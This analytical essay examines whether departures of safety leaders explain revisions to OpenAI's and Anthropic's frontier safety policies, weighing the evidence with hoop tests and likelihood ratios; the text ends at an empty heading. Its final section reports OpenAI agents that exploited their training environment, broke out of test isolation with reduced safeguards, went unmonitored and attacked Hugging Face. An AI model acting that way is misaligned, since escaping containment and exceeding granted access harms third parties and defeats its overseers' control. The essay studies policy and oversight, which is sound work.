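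One change that drew attention at the time was smaller than it looked. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, whereas it had previously refused to release anything above "medium". But the old limit applied *after* safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released such a model if safeguards had lowered its score to "medium". OpenAI planned to check this by rerunning the same capability tests on the safeguarded model. AI Lab Watch considered that totally inadequate because users can get around safeguards that work in ordinary testing, and OpenAI itself now calls the method "flawed". Version 2 may therefore be stricter on this point.

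Whether the framework became weaker also depends on the baseline. Dropping outside audits was a clear retreat from what OpenAI had promised, but it changed little in practice if AI Lab Watch is right. The new framework is stronger on misalignment, which the old text covered in a single sentence. The claim that OpenAI weakened its framework should therefore be assessed clause by clause. The persuasion clause is the best one to test because removing it plainly loosened the framework on paper and there is dated evidence about the removal.

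Even there, experts disagreed about whether the change was a mistake, so a safety leader could have held either view. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. An unnamed safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to test before release and that OpenAI could reasonably handle it through its terms of service.

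### Did Candela's move remove an opponent?

Several of the hoop tests for removed opposition concern what happened before Candela moved.

OpenAI was already considering a change to its approach to persuasion before the move. In the system card of 25 February, 27 days earlier, it wrote, "We are actively working to reconsider our approach to persuasion." The passage is about assessing real-world persuasion better, so it does not show that anyone had yet proposed dropping the category.

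If the matter was still open when the card came out on 25 February, OpenAI settled it in the 49 days before publishing the framework, and Candela moved on day 27. If the decision was equally likely to fall on any of those days, the chance that it came before the move would be 55%. If approval and production took up the last two weeks, the chance would be 77%. The period may begin earlier, because OpenAI could have written the card's passage some time before publishing it.

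The copy of the same document on OpenAI's website contains a table with version 2's three risk categories and thresholds, although the document is dated seven weeks before version 2 appeared. Someone most likely inserted the wrong table later, because the rest of the card scores the model in the four old categories, and the table stands where the text introduces a list of other risks. If the table were original, it would show that OpenAI had settled the new categories before Candela moved, and the removed-opposition explanation would fail for persuasion. An archived copy from February 2025 would show whether the table is original.

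*Did Candela have a say?* Almost certainly, since he ran the team that maintained the document.

*Did he oppose the change?* No public source reports that he did. His LinkedIn post was cheerful, but he still worked for OpenAI when he wrote it, so the lack of any complaint is weak evidence that he didn't oppose the change. This test is inconclusive.

*Did OpenAI decide after learning that he was going?* This is also unknown.

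Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks only risks that meet five criteria, including that the harm be severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that it be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says that persuasion does not meet the criteria, and it credits a recent framework from Meta with helping to shape them. If that account is accurate, persuasion may have been dropped as a by-product of a general rule. Anyone who objected would then have had to oppose the rule or ask for an exception, and records of a dispute might never mention persuasion.

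Mądry is arguably more likely to have been the opponent. He led the team when OpenAI wrote the 2023 framework, which included persuasion as one of its four risk areas. But OpenAI was still grading models for persuasion in February 2025, seven months after his move. If he had been the only obstacle, the change would probably have come sooner.

His move could still have contributed gradually. In May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board, and the original members included Mądry, Weng and John Schulman. By April 2025 all three had left the company or changed jobs. Anyone who wanted to drop persuasion from the framework then faced fewer senior people who might object, though no source says that any of the three would have objected.

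### What "closely involved" is worth

Removed opposition requires that the leader had a say in the revision, and the spokesperson's remark that Candela was "really closely involved" in preparing version 2 supports this. The remark also seems to count against removed opposition, because people do not usually block documents they are helping to write, but Candela could have been involved without agreeing with the revision.

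The statement does count heavily against one version of the explanation, in which Candela refused to reopen the framework and his colleagues wrote a new one after he left. Suppose a company would describe a former head this way 90% of the time if he did not object to the new text, but only 5% of the time if he had refused to work on it. The likelihood ratio against the refusal is then 18, or 12.6 dB.

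The statement is much weaker evidence against a narrower version, in which he worked on the text but resisted one clause. In that case, the company could truthfully say the same thing and would have good reason to. If it would do so 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and at 30% it is 3. These percentages are guesses, but it is hard to choose plausible ones that make the statement decisive.

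A reporter had asked the spokesperson why the official responsible for catastrophic risks had stepped down, and an answer that stressed continuity suited OpenAI. But Candela and many of his colleagues could have contradicted a false statement, so this one is probably true. However, "involved in preparing" could describe the main author or someone who commented on drafts.

Reports of David Robinson's essay in The Atlantic differ on his role in writing the framework. The Israeli newspaper Globes says he led the drafting of the current version, presumably version 2, while Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* says he only helped draft it. If Robinson did lead the drafting, Candela may have had less control over the wording than the spokesperson's remark suggests.

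Candela could have helped draft the text and still opposed parts of it. For example, he might have written the thresholds for biological weapons and argued for keeping persuasion. His move changed the persuasion clause if his colleagues cut it after he left because nobody else defended it, but not if Altman overruled him in early March. The spokesperson's statement would be true in both cases.

### Protest and handover

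If Candela stepped down in protest, he must have opposed the revision and known about it before deciding to go. He knew about it, but the form of his exit makes protest unlikely. Jan Leike and Miles Brundage left OpenAI altogether and explained their reasons in public, while Candela stayed, took a junior post and gave a personal reason. If one protester in ten would choose an internal transfer, compared with half of the leaders who move for other reasons, the transfer alone is five-to-one evidence against protest. Protest remains possible, because a quiet transfer would let an unhappy leader keep a salary and avoid a public quarrel.

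The Handover hypothesis must pass two hoop tests. Candela must have worked on the revision, which the company says he did, and he must have mostly finished before he moved. OpenAI published a 21-page document within hours of a reporter's enquiry, so the text was ready by then. Three weeks would be a short time to write a framework of that length, take it through the Safety Advisory Group and get the leadership's approval. Most of the content was therefore probably settled by 24 March, though single clauses could easily have changed later.

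The weaker part of this explanation is the claim that Candela moved because the work was finished. His post was about wanting to write code again, and there is no sign of an agreement that he would move once the draft was done. If he would have moved that month whatever the state of the draft, the timing was a coincidence. Either way, his move did not change the framework.

### Was there a common cause?

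The reorganisation of safety work is the best candidate for a common cause of the change of head and the new framework. It began by mid-February, before either event. It took governance away from Candela's team and divided up the rest, which left him with a smaller job. It also matches part of the new text. In 2023 the Preparedness team maintained the framework, whereas in version 2 the Safety Advisory Group oversees it and approves the descriptions of how each danger could arise.

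The reorganisation explains less of the text than it might seem to. The Safety Advisory Group was already in the 2023 version, though Obsolete describes the new framework as introducing it. The system card of February 2025 shows the group deciding risk levels. The reorganisation gave the group a larger share of the work, but nothing connects the reorganisation with the removal of persuasion.

Mark Chen's appointment as chief research officer is another possible cause, but it cannot have started OpenAI's rethink of persuasion, which the company had disclosed a month earlier. *Leadership updates* (2025), published on 24 March, announced the appointment, with a brief to advance "capability and safety". That was almost exactly when Candela moved, but the announcement does not mention Preparedness. "Three weeks ago" is also a round figure, so the two events may be several days apart.

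Critics blamed competition, including Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, who told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure "really governs their decisions". OpenAI's own account partly fits this explanation, since the company said it needed tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. The Financial Times had reported the week before that the company had cut safety testing from months to days.

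OpenAI also had a technical reason to revise the framework. In the February system card it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, which would cross its high-risk threshold. It would soon need to say which safeguards would make such a model safe to release, and the 2023 framework had little on that. Competition and the approaching threshold both predate Candela's move and would have put pressure on whoever ran Preparedness. But no evidence connects either with his decision to change jobs, so they are reasons for the revision and not, as far as anyone knows, common causes of both events.

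### Ranking the explanations

From most to least likely, the explanations of this pair are:

1. Handover. It fits the company's statement and the short gap before publication, but depends on an untested assumption about why Candela moved when he did.
2. Common cause, through the reorganisation. It is the best explanation of the governance clauses and is compatible with handover. Candela may well have finished his part of the draft while his job was shrinking.
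3. Coincidence. Candela's own account supports it, but the reorganisation affected his post so directly that an entirely unrelated move is harder to believe.
4. New author. Agarwal took over governance before the text appeared, and could have shaped those clauses without needing Candela's post. There is no evidence that she proposed the others.
5. Removed opposition. It is still possible for persuasion and the other looser clauses, but no public evidence shows that Candela opposed any of them.
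6. Protest.

Removed opposition is low on the list but not negligible. For the persuasion clause, an investigator could start from odds of 1 to 3, as in the earlier invented example, and multiply them by 1.3 because the dates are close. That factor is small because OpenAI loses 5.8 safety leaders a year. Dividing the odds by between 1.5 and 3 to account for the spokesperson's statement gives a probability between 13% and 22%. Starting from even odds would give between 30% and 46%, so the prior matters more here than anything OpenAI has said.

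The proposal to drop persuasion, as it went to the Safety Advisory Group, with its date and any comments, could change the ranking of explanations. It should exist if OpenAI followed its 2023 procedure. If the group approved it before Candela's colleagues knew he was leaving, the removed-opposition explanation fails for the persuasion clause. If Candela objected and the group set the proposal aside, but OpenAI adopted it after he moved, that explanation ranks first.

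## Did a change of people produce Anthropic's February 2026 policy?

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, led the rewrite and published a long first-person account of it the same day. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, 16 months after the company made its original commitments, so he fits the new-author explanation better than anyone did at OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safety at Anthropic, reportedly resigned the month version 3.0 came out.

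### What Anthropic changed and why

In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause. Karnofsky called the move away from it the biggest change in version 3.0.

Anthropic now promises to delay a "highly capable" model in only two situations, and both depend on its competitors. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will wait for a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until it matches them.

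| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever safeguards fell short | Promised in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against theft of models by hostile states | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Models that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic had to show that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No separate threshold |
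| Safeguards already in place | Required | Kept |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular series | Every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
| Safety goals | No published list | A public "roadmap" that is not binding |

Anthropic therefore loosened its commitments about future models and tightened those about disclosure. GovAI disliked the rewrite at first but viewed it more positively after closer study, mainly because it thought the roadmap and risk reports would make the company more transparent.

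Anthropic attributed the policy to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company conceded that this had not happened yet.

A second reason concerns incentives. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to meet security standards that it did not think it could meet, and therefore would have had to pause. Karnofsky wrote that he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He wanted to remove that pressure, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls.

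The thresholds were also hard to judge. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of helping novices make biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after paying for a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but admitted that crossing it was getting harder to rule out. Two weeks later it removed the threshold. The policy rewrite was too far advanced by then for Opus 4.6 to have prompted it. A sceptic could still suspect that Anthropic removed the threshold because it was about to cross it, since Karnofsky himself gives the approach of the higher thresholds as a reason for the change.

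### When did the work begin?

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reproduces comments by Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, that can be set beside Karnofsky's dates.

| When | What happened | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Karnofsky works with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on the idea of responsible scaling policies | Karnofsky |
| September 2023 | Anthropic adopts version 1.0 | Anthropic |
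| About September 2024 | Karnofsky begins to spend much of his time advising Anthropic on its policy | Karnofsky |
| January 2025 | He joins full-time. Staff can already read discussion of something like version 3.0 | Karnofsky, Thomas |
| February 2025 | He starts pushing for the rewrite | Karnofsky |
| March and May 2025 | Anthropic issues versions 2.1 and 2.2, which keep the old structure | Anthropic |
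| November 2025 or earlier | Staff can read drafts much like the final text | Thomas |
| February 2026 | The board approves the rewrite "very recently" | thezvi |

The November date assumes that Thomas, who spoke of "at least the past 3 months", was writing soon after the release.

The two men disagree by a month about the start. One of them may have misremembered, or Karnofsky may have raised the idea in January and begun to press it in February. Or somebody else may already have been discussing the change when he arrived, which would weaken the new-author explanation. The January 2025 documents would settle the question.

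Anthropic tried to work within the old policy first. Karnofsky describes attempts to prepare for the next level of safeguards, where the choice seemed to be between long shots that would probably waste resources and ordinary, incremental security work. Anthropic also says it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy.

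Karnofsky discussed two further alternatives. Anthropic could have written the new policy but held it back until it needed to invoke the old one's escape clause, the footnote about competitors with weaker safeguards. He thought this would leave staff with two incompatible plans, though he conceded that it would not obviously have been wrong. Or Anthropic could have published the roadmap and the risk reports and kept the old commitments. He thought the roadmap, which aims at achievable goals, conflicted with the old requirements, which the company had based on what would make risk low.

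Karnofsky names nobody who objected. He mentions a fair amount of discussion inside the company about whether the roadmap would have as much force as the old commitments, and says that people who saw previews sent him many questions about how Anthropic was presenting the change. He calls the process "very long and effortful" and wishes it had gone faster. Resistance would explain a year of delay, but so would busy executives having to agree on a new document and on goals for several teams.

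### Had Karnofsky changed his mind?

A new author is a more convincing cause if he already held the idea when he arrived. Karnofsky says that he never saw a voluntary pause by one company as a main goal of these policies. His aims in 2023 were to push companies to work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that laws could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He points to METR's introductory post from that year, which suggested that companies reserve the right to carry on if less careful rivals were racing ahead.

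One commenter disputed this, citing a report Karnofsky wrote before he joined Anthropic. It described commitments under which a company would, if needed, delay development until its safeguards were ready. Karnofsky had also written that these policies could create wide agreement that "pausing under certain conditions would be good". He replied that the agreement was meant to lead to regulation, and that the report had suggested escape clauses for companies whose rivals did not take part.

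Karnofsky has the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether one company should pause alone, because the escape clauses are in texts that he wrote or helped to write long before version 3.0. Oliver Habryka, one of the policy's sharpest critics, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, but he exempts Karnofsky from this complaint.

Karnofsky admits that he did change his mind on another question. He had helped promote the approach of working out which safeguards would make risk low and committing to them, assuming that companies would push back against targets they couldn't reach. He now thinks that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had believed. He formed part of that view while advising Anthropic on how to carry out its policy, so while he changed the policy as its author, the company's experience also changed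 his views.

His proposal also had some precedent at Anthropic. Version 1.0 already allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and GovAI notes that version 2.0 broadened this to cover a rival that was only about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic issued version 2.0 in October 2024, around the time Karnofsky began advising it and three months before he joined. In a review of the policy's first year, the company had concluded that it needed "more flexibility" in its policies. Version 2.0 also lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six and replaced several specific test requirements with general ones.

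Outsiders had already complained before version 3.0 that Anthropic was loosening its policy. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objected that the company had dropped a promise to define warning-sign tests for the next level of models in advance. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company could change the policy at any time, citing its process for approving changes. A smoking gun would have been a proposal Karnofsky wrote before joining, with clauses nobody at Anthropic had thought of. The evidence shows only an idea that he and the company had both held in some form since 2023.

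### Could a resignation that month have mattered?

Sharma's reported resignation came at least a year after the rewrite began, so it did not prompt the rewrite. If the near-final drafts date from November, the resignation also came too late to shape most of the text.

Sharma's departure could still have removed a last obstacle, because the board approved the rewrite only shortly before publication. In that case, a nearly finished draft waited for months and was approved within weeks of an objector leaving. But the wait has an ordinary explanation. Anthropic published its first roadmap and first risk report with the new policy, and the drafters asked the people who would carry out each roadmap goal whether it was feasible. Staff were also still commenting on drafts. The company's rules gave Sharma no formal part in changing the policy, so he could have held up the draft only through informal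 influence, and there is no sign that he did.

The dates fit better with Sharma having left in protest. That explanation has to pass two hoop tests, that he could have known the change was coming and that he opposed it. It passes the first, because staff could read the drafts for months.

The timing of a February resignation is some evidence that it was a protest against the rewrite. Suppose that a staff member resigning over the rewrite was equally likely to leave in any of the four months from the last drafts to the month after publication, and that someone leaving for unrelated reasons was equally likely to leave in any month of the year. A February date is then three times as likely for a protest resignation (1/4 against 1/12). If, before considering the date, one such resignation in ten is a protest against a policy, the date raises the odds of protest from 1:9 to 1:3, a probability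 of 25%. These numbers are guesses, and a resignation letter naming the policy would outweigh them, but they show that an unrelated reason can still be more likely even when the date is striking.

Anthropic's own rate of departures is also unknown. Even if only one safety leader leaves per year on average, there is a 22% chance that at least one leaves in the three months before a given revision, so the timing is only weak evidence that a departure caused the revision.

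### Competition and the Defense Department

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) paired this with recent remarks by the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who doubted that any one company could slow down without regulators.

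Competition almost certainly helped to cause the rewrite. It explains why Anthropic made its remaining promises to delay depend on what rivals do, which design flaws alone would not have required. It explains the timing less well, because Anthropic faced competition throughout the life of the old policy. By 2025, however, the company's expectations of its own progress had changed. According to Karnofsky, the leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to build the required defences in that time without something close to a pause, possibly one lasting years.

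People at Anthropic also stress different causes. The policy's introduction attributes the change to the collective action problem. Kaplan talked about competitors. Karnofsky wrote that the rewrite was "first and foremost" about correcting design flaws, that the lack of regulation was not new, and that he did not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. If the company had invented a reason for the public, its spokesmen would probably have agreed on it. It seems more likely that colleagues supported the same decision for different reasons.

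Pressure from the American government is a weaker candidate. Staff had been reading drafts since the previous year, before the events of February 2026, and the January 2025 discussion came earlier still. The dispute with the Defense Department therefore could not have produced the text, though it could have affected when the board approved it or how many people believed the company's explanation. Readers could easily infer that Anthropic had given way from the headline of Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, which set the change beside the department's threats. But thezvi, who condemns the rewrite, credits Anthropic with standing up for its beliefs in the same confrontation.

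Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy by July 2026 and kept the new structure in all of them. If a passing threat had forced the company to drop its commitment, it might have restored the commitment once the threat faded. In version 3.1 it added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and by version 3.4 it had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy did not cover, though nobody could hold it to that intention. Version 3.2, however, gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and required the Trust's approval of the reviewers. Version 3.4 weakened one requirement, so that Anthropic must share unredacted reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff who have regular clearance.

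### How far to trust an author on his own motives

Karnofsky had reasons to present the rewrite favorably. He led it, works for Anthropic, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. One commenter was astonished that critics wrote long replies to him without mentioning the family's financial interest. He was also writing for the readers most likely to feel betrayed, and an account that stressed lessons learned would reassure them more than one that stressed revenue.

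Dozens of colleagues could contradict his claim that he led the work and had pushed for it since February 2025. If he would make that claim 90% of the time when it was true and 1% of the time when it was false, the likelihood ratio is 90. The dates Thomas gives also support him, though Thomas works for the same company. But only he knows why he wanted the change, and he would probably give much the same high-minded reasons whether or not his motives were commercial.

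Some of his admissions were against the company's interest. He wrote that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself to pause, which supports its critics' main complaint. His admission that he felt pressure on the company's risk assessments is harder to weigh, because it embarrasses Anthropic but is also his best argument for dropping the thresholds.

A reader who rejects every motive Karnofsky gives can still rely on the order of events. The rewrite had an advocate inside the company a year before it appeared, and the reasons for it were under discussion well before the Defense Department dispute. No vacancy had to open for Karnofsky to take it up. He was an adviser who reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and he doesn't say that he replaced anyone. If he secretly wanted to protect sales, he would still be the author, and the new-author explanation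 would hold with a different motive.

Karnofsky's account cannot show that his arrival made the difference, because an adviser who led a change the executives already wanted would describe his work in almost the same words as one who talked them into it. If the first adviser would write such an account 70% of the time and the second 90%, the account favors persuasion by a ratio of only 1.3. Kaplan, who as Responsible Scaling Officer had to join in proposing the policy, gave TIME his reasons for dropping the unilateral commitments, but his remarks about competitors don't show whether he already held that view before Karnofsky began pressing for the change.

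### What the tests leave standing

| Explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| New author | Passes its hoop test. Karnofsky took up the policy long before Anthropic settled the text. No smoking gun, because Anthropic already had a version of the idea. |
| Common cause | Competition and the approaching thresholds help to explain the rewrite, but nothing connects either with Sharma's resignation. |
| Coincidence | The likeliest account of the resignation's timing, and compatible with a new author who needed no vacancy. |
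| Protest | Possible. Staff could read the drafts, but Sharma's opposition is not established. |
| Removed opposition | Ruled out as the start of the rewrite. Barely possible as the removal of a last objector, and no objector is known. |
| Handover | Nothing suggests that anyone who left had drafted the text. |

How much Karnofsky, the new author, mattered depends on what Anthropic would have done without him. In 2023 and 2024, senior staff defended the old commitments in public. When a critic said the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted them. Karnofsky's scepticism about pausing unilaterally set him apart from such colleagues, which suggests that he brought a view the company lacked.

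By 2026 several of them agreed with Karnofsky. Thomas called the original approach "a pretty bad way for responsible AI developers to set safety policies" and said he and others had shown poor judgement in presenting the commitments as ironclad. Hubinger said the old theory had depended on regulation, which was now extremely unlikely. Karnofsky may have persuaded them, but they could have reached the same view without him because of the political climate and the difficulty of the tests.

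Once a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to pause, use its escape clause or rewrite the policy, and its leaders thought a model could cross one within two years. Without Karnofsky, Anthropic would probably have dropped the promise to pause by about 2028, or kept it on paper while using the escape clause. His arrival more plausibly affected when the promise was dropped and what replaced it. He wanted to change the policy well before Anthropic had to, because he thought a late change would send a worse signal to other companies. The risk reports grew out of a safeguards report he had worked on in 2025, and he put much of his effort into the roadmap. A different author, or a rushed one, might have dropped the same promise and replaced it with less.

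## Why did OpenAI decide in August 2026 to rewrite its framework?

OpenAI lost several safety leaders in the summer of 2026 and announced on 18 August that it would change its Preparedness Framework. In between, it discovered that its own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it concluded that Astra, its next model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI gave both findings as reasons for the change, so the rival explanations to the departures are stronger here than they were in April 2025 or at Anthropic.

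| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July | WIRED reports that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, is leaving, and that OpenAI has merged its safety and research teams |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its agents as the likely attackers |
| End of July | OpenAI breaks up its Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times, which OpenAI disputes |
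| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra has reached the Critical level of hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces stricter rules for training models and says it will change the framework |

The dates of the attack and its discovery come from the technical report OpenAI published later in August. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were taking internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards when they got past the controls meant to isolate them.

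### Was a rewrite already planned?

"Rewrite" is mostly the journalists' word. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described OpenAI as "rewriting the whole thing". OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), used the milder phrase "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework", though executives may have gone further when they spoke to reporters. By 18 August OpenAI had changed its working rules for training and testing and, separately, had promised a new framework text, which is the only one of the two that would count as a revision.

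OpenAI had been making general promises to update its framework for over a year. In April 2025, its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* called the framework "a living document" that the company expected to keep updating. OpenAI had also said it expected to update the text before any model reached Critical. In May 2026, when it published its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and announced no rewrite.

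On 7 August, OpenAI still seemed content with its framework. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework had already guided it through other transitions and that it was "applying the same principle here". On 18 August, it wrote that it needed "a broader approach". If those statements reflect what executives thought, they decided on the rewrite between those dates, after all the July departures. The explanation that the departures removed opposition therefore passes its timing test, but so would almost any explanation based on an event in July.

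However, a company can keep a plan private, so it is safer to place the decision between 28 May, when OpenAI last described the framework as its foundation without mentioning a rewrite, and 18 August. All the summer's departures fall within those 82 days, so we cannot tell from the dates alone whether they came before or after the decision.

By 7 August OpenAI knew about both the attack and Astra, so neither explains why its public position changed over the next eleven days. It may have needed the time to work out what to do. Press coverage could also have hurried the announcement, which came a day after news sites were repeating the Financial Times' story about the Preparedness team. A company accused of disbanding its risk assessors has a reason to publish good news about safety quickly. The post must have been in preparation for longer than a day, since it covers weeks of engineering work,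 so in that case a disputed report of a departure would have affected the date of the announcement but not the decision.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and gave responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. Others repeated the report, including Dent (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. A spokesperson told The Next Web that "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same statement word for word, so the two articles count as one denial. The Financial Times has not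 withdrawn its report.

OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, and he held the job for about five months. The Next Web reports that he is staying at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. That work is close to one of the three subjects the spokesperson listed, so he may be one of the leaders who report to Jain. If so, the two sides could be describing the same arrangement and disagreeing over whether three subject leaders under a head of safety still count as a team.

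Some inferences hold whichever side is right:

| Inference | If OpenAI broke up the team | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Scandinaro's move counts as a departure | Yes | Yes, if the report of his move is right |
| OpenAI could still assess catastrophic risks in August | Yes, because it assessed Astra about a week later | Yes |
| The breakup cleared the way for the rewrite | Possible, but no evidence supports it | No, because there was no breakup |
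| OpenAI cares less about catastrophic risk | Doesn't follow, since it may have moved the work closer to the engineers | Doesn't follow |

The Next Web cautions that OpenAI has not said who made the August decision, and this is true under both versions. Someone ran the tests on Astra and concluded on the night of 6 August that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. That person may have belonged to the old Preparedness team, whatever replaced it, or neither.

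If Scandinaro was an obstacle to the rewrite, his move removed it just in time. The head of Preparedness is one of the people who can propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so he surely had a say in its sister document too. But no public source gives his view of the proposed changes. His previous employer rewrote its own policy in the month he left, which suggests that he was at least used to the idea.

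### Could Heidecke have left because of the attack?

WIRED reported on Friday 10 July that Heidecke had told staff he was leaving. The attack on Hugging Face began the next day, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, so the attack cannot have caused his resignation. His departure is also unlikely to have caused the attack, which began too soon afterwards for anyone to have noticed his absence.

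Not For Private Gain, however, traces the problem back two months, to when models in training learned how to exploit their training environment. Heidecke might have left over this if he had known about it in May or June, but The Next Web reports that the breakout ran for months before anyone caught it. If that is right, he did not know.

Heidecke could still have known that the safeguards were weak. OpenAI has admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its researchers thought important. Suppose that Heidecke asked for wider monitoring, did not get it and left, and that the same lack of monitoring then allowed the attack that led to the rewrite. Weak monitoring would then have caused both his departure and the rewrite, and their timing would not be a coincidence. This story fits every date in the table, but no source mentions such a request, so it is only a lead to follow up.

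The timing test gives a different result for Scandinaro, whose reported move came after 20 July. OpenAI's executives could have reassigned him because of the attack, in which case the attack caused both his departure and the rewrite. The Next Web's account suggests another reason, that OpenAI was streamlining itself before a stock market listing, and the merger of safety and research had begun before the attack. A plan for the Preparedness team dated before 20 July would rule out the attack as the reason for his move.

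It is hard to argue that either man left in protest against the rewrite. Nothing suggests that a rewrite was under discussion when Heidecke decided to leave, and a head of safety would be unlikely to resign because the rules were about to become stricter. He may well have objected to the merger, which put his teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, but that would not be a protest against the rewrite.

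### Are the new rules stricter?

The removed-opposition hypothesis, as commentators usually mean it, predicts that a company will loosen its rules after the person defending them leaves. The rules OpenAI described on 18 August are mostly stricter than its earlier ones.

| New rule | Under the April 2025 framework | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The strictest security for all work on Astra | Safeguards during development for any model that reaches Critical | Mostly an existing rule, which OpenAI applied before it had settled the rating |
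| Monitoring of all training and testing in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, or more so, use tools | Safeguards before release for Sol, which OpenAI rated High, one level below Critical | Stricter |
| Stronger evidence, throughout training, that a model behaves as intended | Safeguards against misaligned models for large-scale internal use | Stricter |

With these rules and a pause in training, OpenAI took on a greater burden than it needed to if it only wanted to look responsive. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computing it covers. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. The company also stopped some training for two weeks and did not restart its largest planned run until 28 August.

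Suppose that new rules would be stricter 10% of the time if the departure of a defender had prompted them, and 95% of the time if the attack had. Stricter rules would then give a likelihood ratio of 9.5 against removed opposition, or nearly 10 dB. If the odds of removed opposition started at 1 to 3, its probability would fall to about 3%. These percentages are invented, but with any reasonable percentages the direction of the change would be strong evidence against removed opposition.

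That result covers only the working rules. OpenAI could tighten its monitoring and still loosen the framework, for instance by replacing fixed thresholds with safety arguments that it judges itself. Whether that counts as loosening would be as debatable as it was at Anthropic, and a safety leader might well have resisted the change.

Removed opposition also has a reverse form, in which the leader stood in the way of *stricter* rules. Stan notes that Heidecke's work included testing models for dangerous capabilities, and someone who had built a system around such tests might have seen little need to monitor every training run. The merger could also have made stricter rules easier to adopt, since an executive in charge of both research and safety can impose rules on training that a separate safety department could only request. Emails about monitoring from before July would help test this explanation.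 If Heidecke's teams had asked for monitoring and research leaders had refused, the reverse form fails for him, and the attack led to a change that he had been unable to secure.

The match between the new rules and the attack is better evidence of why OpenAI rewrote its framework than the company's stated reasons. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs. The model that escaped was not being monitored because, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters, the company had underestimated it. The new rules close that gap. OpenAI later replayed the recorded attack with the expanded monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging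 Face.

The Astra finding explains other parts of the rewrite. Astra had no role in the attack, and monitoring of all its tool use began on 7 August, the day OpenAI announced its finding about the model. Either event might have been enough to prompt a revision. The attack seems to better explain the rules that apply below Critical, because the Astra finding gave no reason to monitor weaker models.

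### Did the reorganisation and the rewrite share a cause?

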